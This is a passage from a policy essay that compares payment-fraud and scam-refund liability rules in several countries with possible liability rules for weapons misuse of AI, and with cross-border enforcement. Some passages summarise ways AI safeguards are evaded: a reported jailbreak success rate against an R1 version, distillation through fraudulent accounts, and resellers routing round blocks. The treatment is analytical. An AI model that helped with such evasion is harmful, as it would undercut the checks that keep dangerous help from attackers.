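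Visa's ratios would be useless against weapons misuse, because if one user in ten million is planning an attack, even a very careless application will never come near 0.5%. Mastercard's two-report trigger would work better. A rule could require a cloud provider to investigate within a day if two independent companies raised serious alarms about a new business customer. A gateway that kept serving an application after a confirmed warning could owe a fixed charge.

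### The chip-card deadline

For years American cards stored their details on a magnetic stripe, which thieves could copy onto a blank card. A chip creates a new code for each payment, so a chip card is much harder to copy. Chips helped only if the bank issued a chip card and the shop had a terminal that could read it, so each side had reason to wait for the other.

On October 1, 2015, the major card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud in most American shops. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop couldn't read chips, the loss moved to the shop's side. The issuer still paid if only the shop had upgraded, if both had, or if neither had. A shop that had rarely paid for this fraud could now lose the full price of a television, but could avoid that by buying a chip terminal for a few hundred dollars.

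Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. But fraud also moved online, where chips don't help. The Federal Reserve found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud increased, though some of the growth in online fraud would have happened anyway as more people shopped online.

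A similar rule could apply to safety identifiers. If the tutoring firm sent none, it would be liable for misuse that the developer could have stopped by blocking one student. If the firm sent them and the developer ignored its own alarms, the developer would be liable. A court would only have to determine which company lacked the safeguard. This rule works better for precautions that a company has either taken or not than for monitoring, because a developer could install a poor classifier and claim to have upgraded. Attackers could also move to open-weight models, much as card thieves moved online.

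### Identity checks and confidential reports

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must verify their customers' identities, as some proposals would require of cloud providers. They must also monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions, generally those of $5,000 or more, to the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. A bank normally has 30 days to file a report after detecting the facts that prompted it.

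The law protects the bank and its staff from civil suits over the report and forbids them from telling the customer about it. Banks that register with the Treasury can also share suspicions of money laundering or terrorism with one another under similar protection.

AI companies have no equivalent protection when they warn one another about a dangerous user. A similar secrecy rule would also prevent them from alerting a customer who may be the attacker, whereas Anthropic's newest system would warn that customer.

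A bank can also be punished for failing to monitor transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years. A similar duty to monitor would remove much of the advantage that an AI company gains by choosing not to learn about its users.

But banks report many innocent people when they fear penalties for missing a criminal. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The institute has an interest in lighter reporting duties, and a report that nobody follows up may still help a later investigation. Even so, the figure supports a high threshold for reporting suspected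 weapons-related misuse of AI, with no penalty for an honest decision not to report.

### Singapore's order of payment

Scams are harder to deal with than stolen cards because the victim often unknowingly helps the criminal, and several companies may have had a chance to stop the scam. Governments divide the loss in quite different ways.

| Place | Start | Who pays | Most a victim can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
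| Singapore | December 16, 2024 | The bank if it failed a duty, otherwise the telecom company if it failed one | The full loss |
| United Kingdom | October 7, 2024 | The sending and receiving payment firms, half each | £85,000 per claim, unless a firm chooses to pay more |
| Australia | March 31, 2027 | Companies that broke their duties, in equal shares (proposed) | A$1,263,000 per scam through the complaints body (proposed) |
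| European Union | Not before mid-2027 | The payment firm, which can sometimes recover the money from an online platform | The full loss, for scammers who pose as the payment firm |

In February 2022, Singapore announced its plan for sharing scam losses, after about 800 customers of the bank OCBC had lost S$13.7 million (Mothership, *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams*, 2023). Malay Mail (2023) reported that the regulators knew of no other country that made telecom companies share such losses. Rahmat Lim's *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams* (2024) gives the framework's start date and lists the banks, payment firms and mobile operators it covers.

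Suppose a customer receives a text that seems to come from the post office, follows its link to a fake website and types in their bank password. A scammer uses it to take S$20,000.

1. The bank checks whether it met all its duties, which include alerting the customer when money leaves the account. If it sent no alert, it pays the whole S$20,000, even if the telecom company also failed.
2. If the bank met its duties, the telecom company checks its own. According to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*, these include accepting texts with a sender's name only from authorised distributors and filtering out malicious links. If it had no filter, it pays the S$20,000.
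3. If both companies met their duties, the customer receives nothing under the framework.

An infographic from IMDA, Singapore's telecom regulator, describes the telecom company's role as secondary, which explains why the bank comes first. The customer deals with the bank throughout and does not have to work out which company failed.

Nobody has to calculate percentages of fault, so the process can be quick. But a careless telecom company pays nothing if the bank has also failed. Companies also judge their own conduct first, although a customer who disagrees can take the dispute further.

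The framework covers only a small part of the problem. It excludes scams that use malicious software and scams in which victims make the payments themselves. Victims made the payments themselves in about four in five scams reported in 2024, according to Singapore's police. The regulators do not appear to have published any measurement of the framework's effect.

### Britain's equal split

British payment firms must refund most people whom a scammer tricks into sending money by domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, whether or not either did anything wrong. The mandatory refund is capped at £85,000, so someone who loses £100,000 bears the other £15,000 unless a firm volunteers to cover it. The sending firm may also deduct up to £100. It can refuse to refund a customer who was too careless, unless the customer's vulnerability made the scam hard to resist.

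Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reports that firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, in the 18 months to March 2026 (PSR, 2026). Firms rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness, so the promise of a refund doesn't seem to have made people reckless.

The regulator also commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim approves the transfer. Firms that receive scam payments had seldom paid victims before, so the rule gave them a new reason to look for criminals' accounts. The value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The fall was largest at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, which suggests that the rule caused at least part of it. But the rule applied to every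 firm at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But losses from international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase but also prevented £18 million in scams that victims had not yet reported, the net result would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule did more good than harm, because fraud would probably have grown without it.

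Some of Frontier's interviewees complained that the rule makes payment firms pay for scams that begin on social media or by telephone. This resembles the objection to holding one AI company liable for the whole chain. The regulator, the PSR, agrees that technology and telecom companies must act too, and promised to publish data at the end of the year on which platforms scammers use. It planned a formal consultation for December 2026 on changes to the refund rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

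On December 1, the British government backed separate proposals from Ofcom, the communications regulator, that would make it harder for scammers to open advertising accounts and for banned ones to return, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*.

### Bringing in the platforms

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will place duties on companies, beginning with banks, telecom companies and key digital platforms, Australian Treasury (2026) announced in May. Most duties start on March 31, 2027, and more should follow by the end of that year, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page from ASIC, the country's financial regulator.

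The draft rules in Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) would give each kind of company duties that fit its position. Banks would identify risky payments, and platforms would verify new users and advertisers. Platforms would have these duties only if they had at least 200,000 monthly Australian users and belonged to a group with global revenue above A$1 billion. A similar size threshold would be a mistake for duties to catch weapons-related misuse of AI, because a small reseller can give access to a very capable model.

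The Australian government wants companies that broke their duties to share a scam victim's loss equally, according to Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). If someone loses A$90,000 and the bank, telecom company and platform all failed, each would pay A$30,000. If only the platform failed, it would pay the full amount. Treasury prefers equal shares because they avoid long disputes about who was more at fault. Companies also couldn't reduce their payments by blaming a business outside the framework, which would leave the victim to bear that share. Victims with verified losses under A$3,000 would get automatic refunds, because an investigation could cost more than the loss.

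The maximum in the table comes from the draft rules of the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which will hear disputes between victims and companies. The government's draft rules did not yet include a method for dividing a loss, according to Mallesons' *AFCA consults on proposed Scam Rules ahead of SPF launch* (2026). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) reports that regulators will also be able to seek penalties of up to A$50 million per violation and that victims will be able to sue.

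Australia's scheme has no results yet. Australians lost at least A$2.03 billion to scams in 2024, according to figures cited by the national audit office (ANAO), and that total will serve as a baseline. Consumer groups called the draft rules "weak and confusing" in the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026).

EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. It would require a payment firm to refund a customer tricked by someone posing as that firm, provided the customer told the firm and the police. If an online platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it, the payment firm could recover the refund from the platform, so the victim would not have to sue the platform to get the money back.

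An AI law could use the same arrangement for modest losses, letting the company that ran the model recover what it paid from an application firm that had ignored a specific warning. However, a platform can usually tell whether a reported advertisement is fraudulent by examining it, while a suspicious chemistry question may need an expert's judgment, so the warning would have to explain the danger well enough for a small firm to act on it.

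### Lawful customers and lawful content

Companies that pay for their customers' crimes may drop innocent customers as well. Suppose an acquirer earns $250 a month from a small merchant and could owe $200,000 if the merchant breaks Mastercard's rule. The acquirer loses money on average if the monthly chance of a penalty exceeds one in 800. Investigating the merchant properly might cost more than a year's earnings from it, in which case closing the account is cheaper.

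Money-transfer companies have suffered from this reasoning. In February 2015, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of companies that sent money from the United States to Somalia, because it could not meet its regulator's demands for money-laundering controls. The bank had handled most such transfers, and many Somali families depended on them for food and school fees. AI companies could do similar harm by refusing to serve whole countries or every small laboratory that studies pathogens.

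British payment firms' scam controls don't seem to have caused widespread harm. Frontier Economics found more delays and checks, mainly on risky payments, but no clear evidence that people used bank transfers less. The cap on refunds may help, because it limits how much any one customer can cost a firm.

Card networks also influence which legal products people can buy. In July 2025, the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid many adult games after a campaign group pressured payment companies. Steam's owner, Valve, said that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule on illegal and brand-damaging sales. Mastercard denied requiring restrictions on any game and said it allowed all lawful purchases. But its rulebook gives it "sole discretion" to decide what could damage its goodwill, so a cautious acquirer has good reason to forbid more than the law does.

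AI developers already write usage policies that prohibit more than the law does. If legislators also made developers pay for misuse, developers might ban lawful research on explosives detection or the history of chemical weapons, and hosts might ban even more to be safe. A statute should therefore list the kinds of weapons help that companies must block, and protect companies that permit lawful work outside that list. Customers who lose access should also be told why and be able to appeal. Since April 2026, British payment firms have generally had to give 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing an account under a new contract. An AI company that suspects an attack can't wait 90 days, but it can suspend the customer immediately and explain later.

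### Refunds and irreversible harm

British firms closed about 301,500 eligible scam claims in 18 months and paid an average of about £1,050 on each. With that many claims, a payment firm learns quickly which controls work, and a regulator can notice a 21% fall within a year. Weapons attacks are too rare to provide such feedback.

The British results provide some evidence for strict liability. Firms improved their controls when they had to pay regardless of fault, and they improved most where the new payments gave them the strongest incentive. But these firms expect to pay claims every day, whereas a small application firm may never encounter an attacker.

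A refund also repairs most of a scam's financial damage, though not the distress. After a biological attack, money can support survivors and pay for treatment, but it can't bring back the dead. A liability rule for weapons misuse therefore has to work mainly by preventing attacks, and legislators should judge each proposed payment by whether it helps prevent them.

Singapore's duties would carry over to AI better than its refunds would. An investigator looking into misuse of the chemistry tutor could check whether each company had met its own duties on screening, warnings and safety identifiers, starting with the company that ran the model, then any gateway, then the tutoring firm. A regulator could fine any company that failed a test alarm, without waiting for an attack.

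Singapore's all-or-nothing payment would be unreasonable for a $10 billion attack. The company running the model might owe everything because it sent one warning an hour late, while a tutoring firm that ignored ten warnings paid nothing. Dividing large losses by fault takes longer but avoids this. If every company met its duties, Singapore leaves the loss with the customer, who at least used the bank account and followed the link. Most victims of an attack would never have used the AI product, so in that case a public fund or an industry pool should compensate them.

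## What happens when the layers are in different countries

Telephone and payment rules work partly because every call or payment reaches a company that a local regulator can punish. An AI service may involve no company in the user's country. Suppose a small British firm owns the chemistry tutor and runs a Chinese open-weight model on machines rented from a Singaporean cloud company. A student in Germany uses the tutor to prepare a chemical attack in Munich, and the victims want compensation.

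### One attack, four countries

Deciding whose law applies is fairly easy. A Munich court can hear the case because the attack hurt people there. Under EU rules, the law of the place of injury normally applies, so the court would apply German law to all three companies. An English court would usually do the same, because Britain kept those rules after leaving the EU. Singapore's courts generally also require the claim to succeed under Singapore law, which gives the cloud company an extra defence.

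It is much harder to obtain the records and enforce a judgment.

| Who | Records of the misuse | Who can demand them | Could victims enforce a Munich judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Germany | The student's own devices | German police | Yes, but the student probably has little money |
| Application firm, Britain | Account, payments and conversations | British authorities, at Germany's request | Uncertain |
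| Cloud company, Singapore | The firm's account, and any files the firm stores there | Singapore's authorities, at Germany's request | Probably not |
| Developer, China | None | Nobody | Possibly, but the developer may owe nothing |

German police would normally request the records through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence under its own law. In 2013 a White House review group found that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Germany and Britain both belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, under which police can first ask the other country to preserve records for at least 60 days. Without that step, the conversations could be gone before the formal request is answered if the tutoring firm deletes them after 30 days.

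Since July 2025 Britain has also been part of the Hague Judgments Convention, a treaty on enforcing foreign civil judgments, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*. The EU belongs to it too. For injuries, though, the treaty mainly covers judgments from the country where the act or omission that directly caused the harm took place. The tutoring firm would argue that any failure to monitor the student happened in Britain. The victims could avoid this dispute by suing in England, but would have to pay for a foreign lawsuit.

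Singapore does not appear to have joined the convention. Its courts generally enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the other country or accepted the jurisdiction of that country's courts. China is also outside the convention, but China Justice Observer, a legal website, reported in about 2019 that Chinese courts had recognised some German and American judgments based on reciprocity. The larger obstacle there is liability, because the developer gave its files away and never dealt with the student or the tutoring firm.

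The victims' most realistic defendant is therefore the British firm, which is probably the poorest of the three companies.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the model is closed and an American developer runs it, the developer receives every request, can block the student and has far more money. The victims could sue it in the United States, as British Columbia has done in California. Skadden's guide for foreign companies, *Civil Litigation in US Courts* (2026), describes pretrial discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, as expansive. An American judge might still decide that a case about an attack in Munich belongs in Germany.

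A closed model does not help foreign investigators much if a Chinese developer runs it in China. The records would exist, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

If the model is again open-weight but the machines in Singapore belong to an American company, the CLOUD Act lets American investigators demand the records. German police can't use that power. Britain and Australia have agreements that let their police send orders directly to American providers, but Germany has no such agreement.

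Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also let German authorities send orders directly to the European representative of a foreign cloud provider that serves the EU. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency, though it can object that the order conflicts with another country's law. The rules less clearly cover the tutoring firm, because they were written for communication and storage services.

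The victims have fewer powers than the police. They can ask an American court to order the cloud company to produce evidence for a German lawsuit, but the Stored Communications Act generally prevents the company from giving private litigants the contents of messages. The victims could learn who paid for the machines, but would have to get the conversations from the British firm.

An American host can also prevent misuse if it runs the model itself. In early 2025, Amazon and Microsoft both began offering R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from their own data centres. The FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, describes companies moving to Chinese open models for customer support and internal code. Users' questions then need not go to China, and the host can filter them. Its filters matter because the model's own refusals may be weak. In September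 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common way around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

Finally, suppose that the British firm has no assets. Jurisdiction over the firm then makes no practical difference, because even an enforceable judgment would collect nothing. To recover money from the cloud company or the developer, the victims would have to prove fault, and neither had any contact with the student. The victims could reliably get paid only by a public fund or by insurance that the firm was required to buy before serving German customers.

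### The EU's reach over foreign companies

The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers if people in the EU are meant to use their systems' output. According to Recital 22, the rule stops companies from avoiding the act by having the work done abroad. The British firm is therefore covered, but the act imposes few duties for a chemistry tutor that only answers questions.

The act can also apply to the Chinese developer. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer that uploads a general-purpose model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as that model's provider. A developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU. Tencent, for example, has released some models under licences that exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. If the Chinese developer does so and the British firm builds the model into a product for EU customers, the British firm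 becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties that come with that, even though it did not train the model.

This rule ensures that somebody is responsible for every model sold into the EU. But it can transfer the duty from a company that could test the model properly to one that can't, and adding a licence clause that excludes the EU takes the developer almost no effort. The Commission could improve the rule by making the exclusion count only if the developer also takes practical steps to keep its model out of EU products.

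Foreign developers must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they offer a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps documents and deals with the AI Office, and must resign and inform the office if the developer breaks the rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, free open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. This limit on the exemption is sensible because the most capable models are the most likely to help an attacker.

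A representative gives the regulator someone to contact but does little to get victims compensated. The revised Product Liability Directive helps victims more, because it lets them claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative when the manufacturer is outside the EU. An app that German students buy directly from a British website may have neither, and a free open-weight model may fall outside the directive.

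Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the AI Office can conduct independent evaluations with access to source code. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office will prefer "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers when those are not enough. If a company has no European assets, the threat to take its model off the European market is stronger than a fine, because countries rarely collect one another's fines. But the threat works only on developers that want European customers, and taking a model off the market can't recall files that people have already downloaded.

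### Suing foreign AI companies in the United States

American courts can also reach some foreign AI companies. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued a Shanghai company and a Singapore company that operate the video generator Hailuo under the name MiniMax. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the grounds that they were foreign. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the court refused and held that it had jurisdiction over both.

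The studios also avoided a common delay in formally delivering a lawsuit to a company in China, which usually means going through the Chinese authorities under another Hague treaty. The companies' American lawyers proposed to accept the complaint on their behalf, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Minimax case marches on* (2026).

This is a copyright case against companies that ran their own service, so it would help victims of an attack only if the foreign company had similar ties to the United States. A developer that only publishes model files has weaker ties. Courts also distinguish between companies in the same group. Bloomberg Law's *Temu Narrows Shein's IP-Theft Suit as Parent Dismissed* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge dismissed Temu's Ireland-based parent, PDD Holdings, from a lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction but kept its subsidiary in the case.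 An AI group could likewise keep its money in a foreign parent and sell through a subsidiary with few assets.

Treaties don't help much with enforcement either. The United States signed the Hague Judgments Convention in 2022 but has not ratified it. Legal 500's *Enforcement of Judgments in Civil and Commercial Matters* (2026) explains that, as a result, no treaty governs foreign judgments in American courts. State law applies instead and usually allows enforcement of ordinary damages if the foreign trial was fair.

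### Moving logs and alerts across borders

Privacy law can stop the companies in a chain from combining what they know. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the German student's conversations can go to Britain fairly freely, because the EU has accepted British privacy law as adequate. It has made no such decision for Singapore, so sending the conversations on to the cloud company there requires extra contractual protection. A foreign court order does not by itself justify sending the data abroad unless an international agreement supports it.

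The GDPR has an exception for saving lives, but it applies only if the person whose data is involved is unable to consent, so it would rarely cover someone planning an attack. A company warning a foreign partner would probably have to rely on an exception for important public interests, which suits rare emergencies better than routine alerts.

A short alert is easier to send than a log. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for a recipient that can't realistically identify anyone from it. If the British firm sends a foreign developer a student's safety identifier with a category and a time, the developer may not be handling personal data, though the firm still is. Governments should agree on a standard format for these alerts, and the conversations should stay where they are until a court or police force asks for them.

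Rules on where companies keep data create another gap. Suppose a host must keep German customers' conversations in Frankfurt and Singaporean customers' conversations in Singapore. Someone who opens an account in each place splits the evidence of misuse between them. The host could run the same detector in both places and compare only risk scores and payment details. This would expose less customer data than moving the conversations, but it would also catch less misuse.

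### Export controls, sanctions and regional blocks

A government can also penalize a foreign company without suing it. Sanctions can freeze the company's assets and forbid others to do business with it. Export controls can deny it chips, as the new American rule on remote access to computing power is meant to do. Both measures can punish a host that knowingly serves attackers, but they have little effect on the use of an open-weight model that is already public, because users don't need to pay the developer or use the developer's machines.

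Developers also impose their own limits. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its regional block to companies controlled through ownership from unsupported regions such as China, including any that are more than 50% owned by companies based there. Before that, a Chinese company could buy access through a foreign subsidiary. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were helping to get around controls.

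Regional blocks do not stop a student in Munich, and they push some customers towards resellers, who have no reason to identify anyone. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 of these services, which they call "shadow APIs", and which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the study appeared. A court would struggle to find these operators, let alone make them pay damages.

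Some resellers may not supply the model they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections sold by three of the services, and answers from 11 of them failed a test designed to identify the model. Such tests are not conclusive, and the three services may not be typical. Still, if an attacker bought access to "GPT-5" from a reseller, victims could not safely assume that OpenAI's model gave the answers.

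### How well developers can identify distant customers

Developers can sometimes identify foreign customers who hide their identity. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

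Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods, timing and other data attached to the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

In September, a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations, naming the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies deliberately spread their requests across several American developers, clouds and gateways, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. Some intermediaries removed the data that would have identified the user. The agencies urge developers, clouds and gateways to compare what they see.

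China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The advisory also contains at least one apparent mistake. It says that DeepSeek had drawn on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model that September.

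Even if the accusations are right, they are weak evidence that developers could find a lone attacker. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account across thousands of accounts, and came from companies with known staff and offices. Someone who asks 20 questions through one reseller leaves far less activity to compare. Identifying a company may not stop it either. Anthropic named Moonshot in February, and the advisory accuses Moonshot of later extracting data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

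The cases show the value of sharing information across layers, since a developer working alone cannot tell who is using its model when an intermediary removes identifying data. The strictest checks should therefore apply to the first company in a cooperating country that sells access to a foreign reseller, much as American telephone rules do with foreign calls.

### Talks between governments

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that their announcements are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. As of November 17, neither government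 had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel might be useful if a Chinese developer discovered that its new model could give dangerous help with biology, and Beijing wanted to warn Washington. It is unlikely to help German police find out who rented a server, because Germany isn't part of it and requests about individual users are too numerous and routine for a channel between two governments.

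Government AI institutes have cooperated more on testing models than on catching people who misuse them. Their international network, which includes the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore but not China, has run joint exercises, including one in 2025 that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. The United States and China also plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Shared tests could help a court in one country judge whether a developer in another took reasonable care, but the institutes have no power to order a company to hand over logs.

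### Three remedies

A country can act alone by placing duties on the nearest company its law can reach. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue that most countries have no leading developers and that small countries usually can't seize a foreign offender's assets. But these countries can enforce their law against the companies that deploy models locally.

Regulators already try to act against foreign AI developers through companies that are bound by local law. In 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek's app was unlawfully sending German users' data to China. DeepSeek did not withdraw the app when asked, so the commissioner reported it to Apple and Google, whose app stores have to obey European law.

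This remedy is weak because the nearest company may know very little. An app store can't judge a chemistry question, and a school that uses the tutor can't test a Chinese model. If either had to pay for an attack, it would probably drop foreign products. The duty should therefore match what a local company can do. An app store could refuse AI apps with dangerous abilities unless the seller has a European representative, insurance and someone who answers urgent police requests. In the Munich case, that would give the victims a solvent insurer and the police a contact in the EU.

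It would not catch someone who goes straight to a foreign website or reseller. Countries could reduce that gap by agreeing that hosts and resellers must, at a minimum, verify customers who want dangerous abilities, keep records for a fixed period, pass on safety identifiers and answer urgent requests within hours. Not every country would need to join. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, so a fairly small group could cover most of the machines that run the largest models.

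The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, shows how such an agreement could work without a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat payments from those countries more cautiously. AI companies could be similarly cautious with resellers from countries that ignore tracing requests. But the scheme would cover the leading models only if China and the United States both took part, and they disagree about whether distillation is wrongful. The scheme would also not cover small models that run on a laptop.

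International law already imposes a more general duty on states. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships and killed sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. It said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. By analogy, Singapore might have to act if Germany warned it that a group was using a server in Singapore to prepare an attack.

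*From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states meet this duty of due diligence by regulating cloud companies, for instance through customer checks, record keeping and targeted suspensions. The duty would grow with the severity of the harm and with the company's knowledge and control. The paper does not claim that companies owe the duty under international law, and it mainly concerns covert pressure by states rather than attacks by individuals. Governments also disagree about how far due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Victims could not invoke the duty directly, and one state can take another to the court only if both accept its jurisdiction.

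UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, provides a firmer basis where the weapons are biological, chemical or nuclear. It requires every state to have and enforce laws against private groups acquiring such weapons, and against anyone who helps them. The resolution doesn't mention AI and doesn't cover firearms or cyberattacks. Still, a government that lets a host ignore repeated warnings about a chemical plot would find it hard to explain how it was enforcing those laws. Germany could make that argument the same day, whereas common minimum duties may take years to negotiate.
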